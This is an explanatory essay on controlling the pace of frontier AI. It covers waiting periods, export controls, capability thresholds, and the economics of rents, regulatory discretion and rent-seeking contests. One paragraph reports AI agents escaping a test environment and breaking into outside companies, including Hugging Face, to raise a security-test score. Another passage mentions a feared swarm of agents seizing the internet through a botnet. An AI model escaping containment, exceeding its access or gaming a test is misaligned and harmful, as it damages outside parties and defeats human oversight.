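# Who controls the pace of AI progress, and who profits from that control

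## What it means to control the pace of AI

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can carry out, and capability growth is the increase in that range from one generation of models to the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

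People set the speed of this growth when they decide how many chips to sell, when to start training a model and what to let it do afterwards. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping development. Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to refusing to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour. Whoever can enforce such a limit can prevent harm, but can also create a shortage and profit from it.

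The rocket engine stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided, and added that AI had not reached it. Partial forms already speed up development. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task.

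### The points of control

The first way to control the pace of AI is through the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes many specialised processors. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic, and leading models take roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Governments can slow the developers that depend on these processors by restricting sales, or speed them up by lifting the restrictions. Amodei wants Washington to use such restrictions against China. According to The Indian Express, he backs limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad.

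The next decision is when to start a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Postponing the run delays everything the model might later do. Anthropic, for example, moved the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to the following January.

Once a model exists, its developer can use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. One way to limit this kind of recursive self-improvement is a waiting period, a fixed time during which nobody may use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported, and Amodei wants the law to require a longer one.

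Outsiders can see a model's release, when customers first get it, better than any other stage, but delaying release is a weak way to slow capability growth. A company can keep a model from the public and still use it to develop the next one. The delay protects people from misuse of that model but slows capability growth only indirectly, mainly through lost revenue. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's proposed law would address this by requiring companies to assess the risks every time they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at release.

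A developer can keep adjusting who may use a model and for which purposes. OpenAI first opened its GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Access also affects how fast rivals progress, because they can train a cheap model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, permanently gives up control of access.

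Governments control much of the chip trade, while companies make most of the other decisions. In the United States, that division became less clear in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the Trump administration took on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

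### Discretion, rent and capture

The vocabulary for abuses of such power is much older than AI. A town that licenses taxis can illustrate it.

Discretion is the authority to decide case by case when no rule settles the answer. A clerk who may license any driver she finds "suitable" has a great deal of discretion, but she would have none if she had to license every driver with a clean record and an insured car.

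Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or firm in its present use. Suppose a taxi driver would keep working for $150 a day, but the town issues so few licences that he earns $250. The extra $100 is rent, because he would drive without it.

Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep a rent through policy or privilege rather than by producing more value. The drivers do this when they pay a lobbyist to oppose new licences, since the spending doesn't provide passengers with any more rides.

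Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. For example, the drivers' association has captured the licensing board if it supplies the board's figures and drafts its rules, and the board then refuses licences that the town needs.

A restriction that creates a rent can still be a good one. The town may cap taxis because its streets are jammed, and the drivers will still collect their $100. Similarly, a limit on new AI models could prevent a disaster and also enrich the companies that already have models to sell.

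### The case for the power and the case against it

A company that trains a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while people who never dealt with the company may bear much of the damage. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a company that does not pay it will tend to go faster than is good for everyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described one such danger, which he offered as a worry rather than a calculation. He wrote in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents pursuing aims their makers never intended might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

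Competition makes the problem worse by creating what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example with invented payoffs, two rival companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company gains more by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races), so both race and gain 1 each when they could have gained 3.

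It is uncertain how far real companies face those payoffs. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that their pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares, however, rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its training delay, although one day's trading is not enough to tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

The two arguments support different remedies. An agreement among the companies would resolve their dilemma but not the externality, because companies that settle on a common speed still weigh only their own gains and losses. Harm to outsiders is a reason to give someone other than the companies a say in the speed.

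A slowdown also helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn hardly anything from them about how AI systems go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

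Opponents ask how else the power to control the pace of AI could be used. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies, which cannot afford to comply, and leave the field to Anthropic and other incumbents. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that applying safety rules from one proposed threshold, 10²⁵ FLOPs, could raise costs for smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. That threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models take.

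Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies. That partly addresses this objection, but a small company would still come under the law as soon as it became a serious rival.

Other critics doubt that AI development needs to slow down. After Anthropic warned about self-improvement, Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accusing the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Delay also harms people. In the same essay where he asks for a slower pace, Amodei cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a reason for urgency.

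Both sides overstate how much can be concluded from the motives of the people involved. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record eleven days before Amodei set out his proposals for a law, and it has an obvious interest in rules that hold back competitors. Those rules might still prevent harm. But even if the danger is real, whoever has the power to slow AI development might also use it for other purposes.

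### How the dispute became practical

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed it. Many technology leaders disagreed, and development continued.

By the summer of 2026 some of those leaders had changed their position. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and Axios noted that the company had disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. Within a week Amodei was asking for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

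In July employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave the number as 1,224 a day after publication. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to control the pace of the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

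The Hugging Face incident happened the same month. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a security test. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these intrusions by date. Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but both sides now had an actual event to argue over.

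In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, frontier developers would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

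The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised evaluators the same access. The next day he wrote that companies need not wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which may forbid rivals to agree on a common pace. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, spoke of the "right path forward" and linked the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Among these responses, only Altman's promise about evaluators committed anyone to a specific action.

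Governments were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Trump and several leading AI companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, in which the companies voluntarily committed to police themselves.

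In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved on to legislation. He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The law he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of self-improvement. It would also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. At about the same time, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar principle, that progress beyond successive thresholds should depend on proof of sufficient safeguards.

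Any such bill will go to a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto, and he told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then probably make deals, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts hearings and document requests well before any comprehensive statute. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

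### Who could hold the power

A single company already controls the pace of progress on its own models. It knows those models better than anyone and can act within a day. It also answers to its owners, and it can withhold a model from everyone else while using it to pull ahead.

Companies could control the pace of AI jointly, perhaps through a body like the one Hassabis proposes, which would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. A cautious company could then slow down without falling behind its competitors. But the arrangement would also give companies an acceptable reason to agree to compete less. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but insisted that a few entities must not control the frontier.

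According to Diario TI, Amodei's plan would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The regulators would not share in the AI companies' profits, but they would rely on the companies for much of their information.

Political leaders can act faster than an agency and have more tools, from export rules to the veto. They also have more to bargain with, because a president who can delay a model can ask for something in return for allowing it.

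Several states acting together could reach developers that no single government can. Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and perhaps working up to a shared speed limit on self-improvement. Each side would find it hard to check that the other complied. The states that lead in AI could also use these agreements to lock in their lead, which is roughly what the *Global Times* accused Washington of wanting.

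## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

Lawmakers must decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to whoever gets the power to slow AI development. They could bar every new frontier model from helping to build its successor for 90 days, which would leave officials nothing to judge. Or they could tell an agency to allow each model once the agency thinks it is safe. Most proposals fall between these two. It is hard to tell how much discretion they give officials, because "discretion" can mean choosing a goal, judging whether a case meets a condition, or granting exceptions.

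### Goals, conditions and exceptions

An agency has the most discretion when it chooses its own goal. It might hold models back to prevent cyberattacks, give workers time to adjust or protect a national lead, and each goal would lead it to stop different models for different lengths of time. A legislature can choose the goal itself by specifying which harms justify holding a model back.

Even then, someone has to judge whether a particular case meets the law's conditions. A duty to report every "critical safety incident" is worded as a fixed rule, but a company still has to work out which incidents are critical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares that phrase with a similar one in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

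Officials who can grant exceptions may agree that a rule covers a model and still exempt the model, perhaps because hospitals need it. This power matters even when officials rarely use it, because every developer can hope for an exception.

In the United States, the executive branch currently makes all three kinds of decision with little law to guide it. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (Mowshowitz) reports that the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model. By October 2026 the administration had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the system's framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Mowshowitz cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who warned that arbitrary and informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation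 because they favour insiders. Mowshowitz added that such decisions make it impossible to plan. Developers have little reason to prepare if they cannot tell what officials will require.

### Why officials abandon good plans

Officials bound by a rule can do better than officials who decide case by case, even though those with discretion could always choose what the rule would have required. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). People act on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the government's best choice may no longer be the policy it should have announced and kept. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

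One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people knew that the government would never put up dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost. So they build there, and the government then puts up the dams and levees.

Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a new product, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would soon have fewer inventions to copy. Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. A government can briefly reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people come to expect the faster rise, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

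The officials in these examples are honest and sensible, and at each point they do what is best for the public, given what people have already done.

### A 90-day hold at day 60

Suppose an agency announces a 90-day waiting period for every new frontier model. Researchers can use the time to study the model. On day 60 the agency reconsiders.

In this invented example, keeping the hold for its last 30 days would prevent $400 million in harm. Waiting those 30 days would cost an unprepared developer $600 million, because its chips and staff would stand idle. If the developer had spent $100 million beforehand on lining up safety studies and work with older models, the same 30 days would have cost it only $150 million.

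| | Developer prepares | Developer does not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $100m | $0 |
| Cost of waiting the last 30 days | $150m | $600m |
| Harm prevented by those days | $400m | $400m |
| Agency's best choice on day 60 | Keep the hold | End the hold |
| Developer's total cost if the agency may choose | $250m | $0 |
| Developer's total cost if the hold is fixed | $250m | $600m |

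If the developer has not prepared, the agency finds that the rest of the hold would cost $600 million and prevent only $400 million of harm, so it lifts the hold. That is the right decision at that point, but the developer can foresee it before training the model. Preparing would cost the developer $250 million in all and not preparing would cost it nothing, so it does not prepare.

If the agency had no power to relent, the developer would prepare, because an unprepared wait would cost it $600 million. Society as a whole, including the developer, would then spend $250 million to prevent $400 million of harm. That would leave society $150 million better off than if the agency could relent on day 60, even though relenting would be the sensible choice by then.

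Ending a hold early is sometimes justified. The first 60 days of study might show that the model is much safer than expected, in which case the last 30 days would prevent little harm. An agency can allow for this by announcing that test results, but not a developer's costs, can shorten a hold. Developers would then gain by preparing well for the tests.

Reputation may also help. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) that a government that expects to face the same choice repeatedly may keep its word to protect its credibility. An AI agency would deal with the same few developers every few months, so it would have a reputation to protect. But an official who expects to leave after the next election has less reason to protect it.

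The US government has already relented in this way, though not under a formal hold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Officials may have learned that the models were safe enough, or decided that the restrictions were too damaging. Without a published decision, other developers could not tell whether safety work or waiting would get the next restriction lifted.

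### A stricter official

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed keeping some discretion in monetary policy but having the government give the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

In a simple version of the model, a government wants employment to be *k* points above its normal level and gives a weight of *a* to keeping inflation down. People foresee what it will do, so employment stays normal and inflation settles at *k*/*a*. If *k* is 2 and *a* is 0.5, inflation is 4 per cent. A central banker who gives inflation a weight of 2 would bring it down to 1 per cent without lowering average employment.

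The same remedy works in the example of the 90-day hold. Suppose the agency's head counts every dollar of harm as two. On day 60 she counts $400 million of harm as $800 million, which is more than the $600 million cost of waiting, so she keeps the hold. The developer prepares because it expects her to do this.

Her strictness can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose the developer has prepared, and tests then show that the last 30 days of the hold would prevent only $100 million of harm. Waiting would cost $150 million, so the public would want the hold to end. But she counts the harm as $200 million, so she keeps the hold in place. Rogoff found a similar drawback in a strict central banker, who does too little for employment when the economy suffers an unexpected shock. He therefore recommended giving inflation extra but not unlimited weight.

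The comparison with central banks is weaker when it comes to checking the official's work. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it, and statisticians outside the Bank publish the inflation rate every month. If the Bank is persistently too strict or too lax, the figures will eventually show it.

An AI agency would have no single figure by which the public could judge it. People disagree about which harms matter and how much delay is worth accepting to prevent them. If nothing goes wrong after a hold, nobody can easily tell whether the hold prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. OpenAI has proposed a new measure of capability called "perplexity", and Amodei gave it credit for this, but the measure doesn't show how much harm a model will cause. The public would therefore struggle to distinguish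 a usefully strict regulator from one that is timid or favours a particular company.

Rogoff also knew which mistake to correct, because the governments in his model always wanted too much inflation. AI regulators could make mistakes in either direction. They might relent too soon because a developer's losses are easy to see, or wait too long because the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a medicine that arrived late. Appointing a stricter official would make the second mistake worse.

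The length of a hold is easier to check than the danger of a model. The central bank comparison therefore supports independent enforcement of a fixed hold more strongly than it supports letting an independent official decide what is safe.

### How rules age

A fixed rule can also fail because the technology changes. AI law already has an example in compute thresholds, which trigger legal rules based on how much computation is used in training.

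The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set a threshold of 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that such laws assumed capability came mainly from pretraining, the first, long stage of training on vast amounts of text. Developers could roughly predict how much a model would improve with more computation and data. Only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, and regulators could find those companies by tracking chips.

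Developers then found other sources of improvement. A "reasoning" model, for example, does extra computation when it answers a question. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore differ widely in what they can do, yet fall on the same side of a compute threshold. The wording of the European law also became outdated. Caputo noted that it covers "models", while risks increasingly come from agents and larger systems built around models.

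Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits. Training computation has nonetheless kept growing, so the European threshold still covers the leading models. But it is a poor guide to which of the many models above it are dangerous, and a dangerous model could fall below it.

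Lawmakers foresaw some of this, so the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep its criteria up to date and allows it to classify a model as a systemic risk by its own decision. The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, likewise started from 10²⁵ FLOPs, but applied only to developers that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability, because it expected dangerous models to need less and less computation.

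Leaving every update to Congress would be slow. Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* creature who needs a whole day to say hello. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a related case for starting with rough commitments and revising them often. He thought the risks were too poorly understood to regulate in detail, but that a mature science of them could take decades to develop.

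But frequent revision brings back the problem of day 60, because a developer that expects a requirement to change may not spend much on meeting it. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules should take effect only after a delay, such as two years, so that officials could not use them to escape an awkward choice. Two years is a long time in AI, so a shorter version would apply each revision only to models whose training has not yet begun. Officials could then learn from experience without rewarding a company that had failed to prepare for the old rule.

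### Where judgment enters Amodei's proposals

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 combine a fixed rule with a great deal of judgment. The waiting period is the more rule-like part. It would last 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14, and would apply only to a significantly more capable frontier model, according to Parekh's two-part newsletter article *AI* (2026). Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the period.

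This design partly avoids the problem of day 60. If the agency can lengthen the wait but not shorten it, developers can count on the legal minimum. The problem returns when the agency considers an extension and must again weigh visible costs against an uncertain benefit.

Officials would first have to judge which models are "significantly more capable". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If each one started a new wait, the waits would overlap. If none did, a company could avoid waiting by improving its models in small steps. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its predecessor, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference counts.

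The limit applies to work on capabilities, so officials would also need to distinguish that work from safety work. A model that finds errors in training software might help with both. The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency has not finished its review when the wait ends. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework that let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. Under such a rule, developers could release models without a completed review because the agency had too few staff.

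How long the wait should be depends on what it is meant to achieve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. According to Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His concern is reasonable, because a waiting period limits how often AI can help to build a better successor but not how much better each successor may be. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

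The threshold proposal addresses the size of each improvement, but it requires much more judgment. In September, Amodei suggested slowing the frontier either by limiting the computation that companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety. Parekh writes that Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down. A qualified agency would run the system.

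Someone must first set the thresholds. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests specifying in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and applying incentives to companies only once they exceed it. Congress could set the thresholds, but they might become outdated, as compute thresholds did. If Congress let the agency set them, the agency would be choosing part of the goal.

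The agency would then have to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is hardest before training begins, when there is no model to test and any decision to stop the run would rest on a forecast. Developers can forecast a model's average error fairly well, but Caputo points out that models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted.

The agency would also have to decide whether safety had kept up. If a model is twice as good at finding security flaws as the last one, and its developer has improved both its monitoring and its protection against theft, there is no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards match the added danger. So the words "matching safety" give the agency more discretion than a numerical capability threshold would suggest. It would face the same question when a developer it had stopped asked to resume.

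Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a model even without an imminent risk. An industry-drafted bill from October would have left much less room for judgment. According to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, it would have restricted the government's power to block models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Such a narrow condition would constrain officials, but it could also delay action until it was too late to prevent the harm.

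Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who would control it. That is a little unfair, because Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Such a process could force an agency to give reasons and follow set steps, but it would not settle how much safety is enough.

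Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, go further and argue that case-by-case regulation is bound to fail. They say nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, fixed capability thresholds have the same problem, because choosing them takes much the same knowledge. A ban would also require judgment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and someone would have to decide when a system had done so. The waiting period requires the least scientific knowledge of these options but also offers the least protection.

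Amodei would keep one source of pressure that the agency could not waive. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with the new law. A court would judge that care after the harm had happened, so a developer that expected the agency to relent on day 60 would still have a reason to prepare. However, a lawsuit would be little use against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

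## How limits on growth create scarcity and rents

A limit on AI, whether set by a fixed rule or by an official, makes something scarce that people want to buy. A cap on how much AI companies may sell is simpler to analyse than a limit on how fast they may improve their models, and it shows where the rent comes from and why companies would compete for it.

### A cap on sales

In this invented market, companies sell units of work done by frontier models. Customers will buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, so they buy 20 units if the price is $80 and 80 units if it is $20. A unit costs $20 to supply, including a normal return for investors. Competition drives the price down to that cost, so the companies sell 80 units and earn no rent.

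The government then caps total sales at 60 units. The price rises to $40, because at that price customers want 60 units. The companies now earn $20 above cost on each unit, for a total rent of $1,200. The 20 units no longer sold were worth between $20 and $40 each to customers, or $30 on average, and would have cost $20 each to supply, so losing them destroys $200 of value. Customers lose $1,400 in total, of which $1,200 goes to the companies.

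Now suppose that each unit also does $20 of harm to outsiders, perhaps because criminals use some of the work to break into computers. Each unit then costs society $40, which is more than customers would pay for any of the 20 units the cap blocks. The cap prevents $400 of harm and gives up $200 of value. Society's net gain of $200 is the most any cap could achieve, and the companies still collect their $1,200.

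A cap on growth creates artificial scarcity unless the growth would harm people outside the companies, in which case the scarcity is justified. The companies profit equally either way, so they have as much reason to ask for a useless cap as for a useful one, and they would defend either by saying that it prevents harm.

Many real caps would be partly justified. If each unit did $10 of harm, the best cap would be 70 units, which would gain society $50 and give the companies a rent of $700. If the companies persuaded the government that the harm was $20 a unit when it was still $10, the government would tighten the cap to 60, which would wipe out society's gain and add $500 to the rent. The companies would like an even tighter cap, because their rent peaks at $1,600 when they sell only 40 units. People disagree about the harm from frontier models by far more than a factor of two, which leaves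 a lot of room for this kind of persuasion.

### The cost of competing for a privilege

In the 1950s economists began to measure losses like the $200 in real economies, and found them surprisingly small. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reproduces a list of their results. Two studies of monopoly in the United States put the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national output. All but one of the estimates for tariffs (taxes on imports) were below 0.2 per cent. The economists left out the equivalent of the $1,200 because they regarded it as a transfer from customers to companies.

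The economist Gordon Tullock challenged these estimates in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), comparing the pursuit of privileges to theft. When a burglar steals $100, the money only changes hands. But burglars also spend time and money on their trade, and householders buy locks, none of which produces anything. Similarly, companies spend money to get privileges from the government, and their customers may spend money to stop them.

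Tullock later gave the example of a company that can spend $99 to force out its competitors and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. The company will do it, and its accounts will show a profit of only $1. Anyone who judges the cost of the monopoly by that profit will think the cost is trivial.

Three journals rejected Tullock's paper, two because they thought it was wrong and one because its ideas were supposedly well known already. An obscure journal eventually published it. Anne Krueger apparently had not seen it when she published much the same theory in 1974 and gave rent-seeking its name.

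In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger studied countries that limited imports by requiring a licence. How people competed for the licences depended on how governments handed them out. If factories received licences in proportion to their capacity, owners built more capacity even when they weren't using all they had. If every importer who applied received a share, too many small importers went into business. If officials chose the recipients, businesses moved to the capital, paid bribes and hired officials' relatives. A government that rationed AI training by how many chips each company owned would likewise give companies a reason to buy chips they didn't need.

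Krueger estimated that rents in India were 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences accounted for about 70 per cent of this. She assumed the licences were worth three-quarters of the value of the imports, which was cautious, since a government committee had reported that they were worth one to five times their face value. She left out rents from investment licences because she had no sound basis for estimating them.

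Krueger had better data for Turkey, covering goods that made up about a tenth of imports in 1968. These goods cost 547 million lira before duties and 1,443 million after duties and other charges. They sold for 3,568 million at wholesale. Krueger allowed wholesalers a 50 per cent markup and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences, which made the licences worth more than two and a half times the original cost of the goods. Imports equalled 6 per cent of national income, so if the sample was typical, import licences created rents of about 15 per cent of national output.

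Krueger described both estimates as rough. They measure the size of the prizes, not what people spent to win them. She argued that people would surely compete for prizes that large, and that if they competed freely, the waste would equal the rent. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) used the same approximation and arrived at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national output in 1980–81. This much larger figure covers more kinds of controls, but it is not independent evidence that people spent that much seeking rents.

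### Five companies compete for 60 permits

Tullock published a model in 1980 that predicts how much rivals will spend. Suppose that five equal companies want the 60 permits, and that each company's share of the permits will equal its share of all the money spent on winning officials over. If a company spends *x* and its rivals together spend *S*, it receives *x*/(*x* + *S*) of a prize worth *V*. It will keep spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar's worth of permits, which happens when *VS*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1. With *n* equal companies, *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each company spends:

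*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

With five companies competing for a prize of $1,200, each spends $192 and gets 12 permits worth $240 in total, a gain of $48. Together the companies spend $960. When each unit does $20 of harm, the cap is set at exactly the right level and gains society $200, but the companies' spending leaves society $760 worse off than it would be without the cap. If the units did no harm, the total loss would be $1,160.

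Each company could have received the same 12 permits if none had spent anything, but a company that stopped spending alone would get none. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) show in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that this waste grows with the number of rivals. Two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize ($600 in this example), and ten spend 90 per cent of it ($1,080).

The number of rivals depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Corchón's *The theory of contests* models this by letting each company choose between the contest and productive work. If productive work would earn each company $48, five will compete for the permits, because a sixth would reduce each company's net gain to $33. The five then give up $240 of productive earnings in addition to the $960 they spend competing. The total is $1,200, the whole rent, as Krueger assumed.

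Rivals spend less on competing for a licence when they are unequal, but low spending can be a bad sign. Suppose a licence is worth $1,200 to the leading company and $400 to a new one. Corchón's formulas imply that the leader will spend $225 and the newcomer $75. The leader will then have a three-in-four chance of winning and an expected gain of $675 after its costs, compared with $600 if the government assigned the licence by coin toss. Total spending is only $300 because the newcomer is unlikely to win, even though the licence is valuable to both companies.

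### Auctions, taxes and free permits

The government can avoid much of this waste by allocating the permits differently.

| How the government limits sales | Where the rent goes | Net effect if each unit does $20 of harm | Net effect if units do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies compete for officials' favour | $960 on the contest, $240 to the companies | −$760 | −$1,160 |
| Auction of 60 permits | $1,200 to the government | +$200 | −$200 |
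| Tax of $20 a unit, with no permits | $1,200 to the government | +$200 | −$200 |
| Free permits based on past sales | $1,200 to existing companies | +$200 | −$200 |
| All 60 permits to one company, without a contest | $1,600 to that company | $0 | −$800 |

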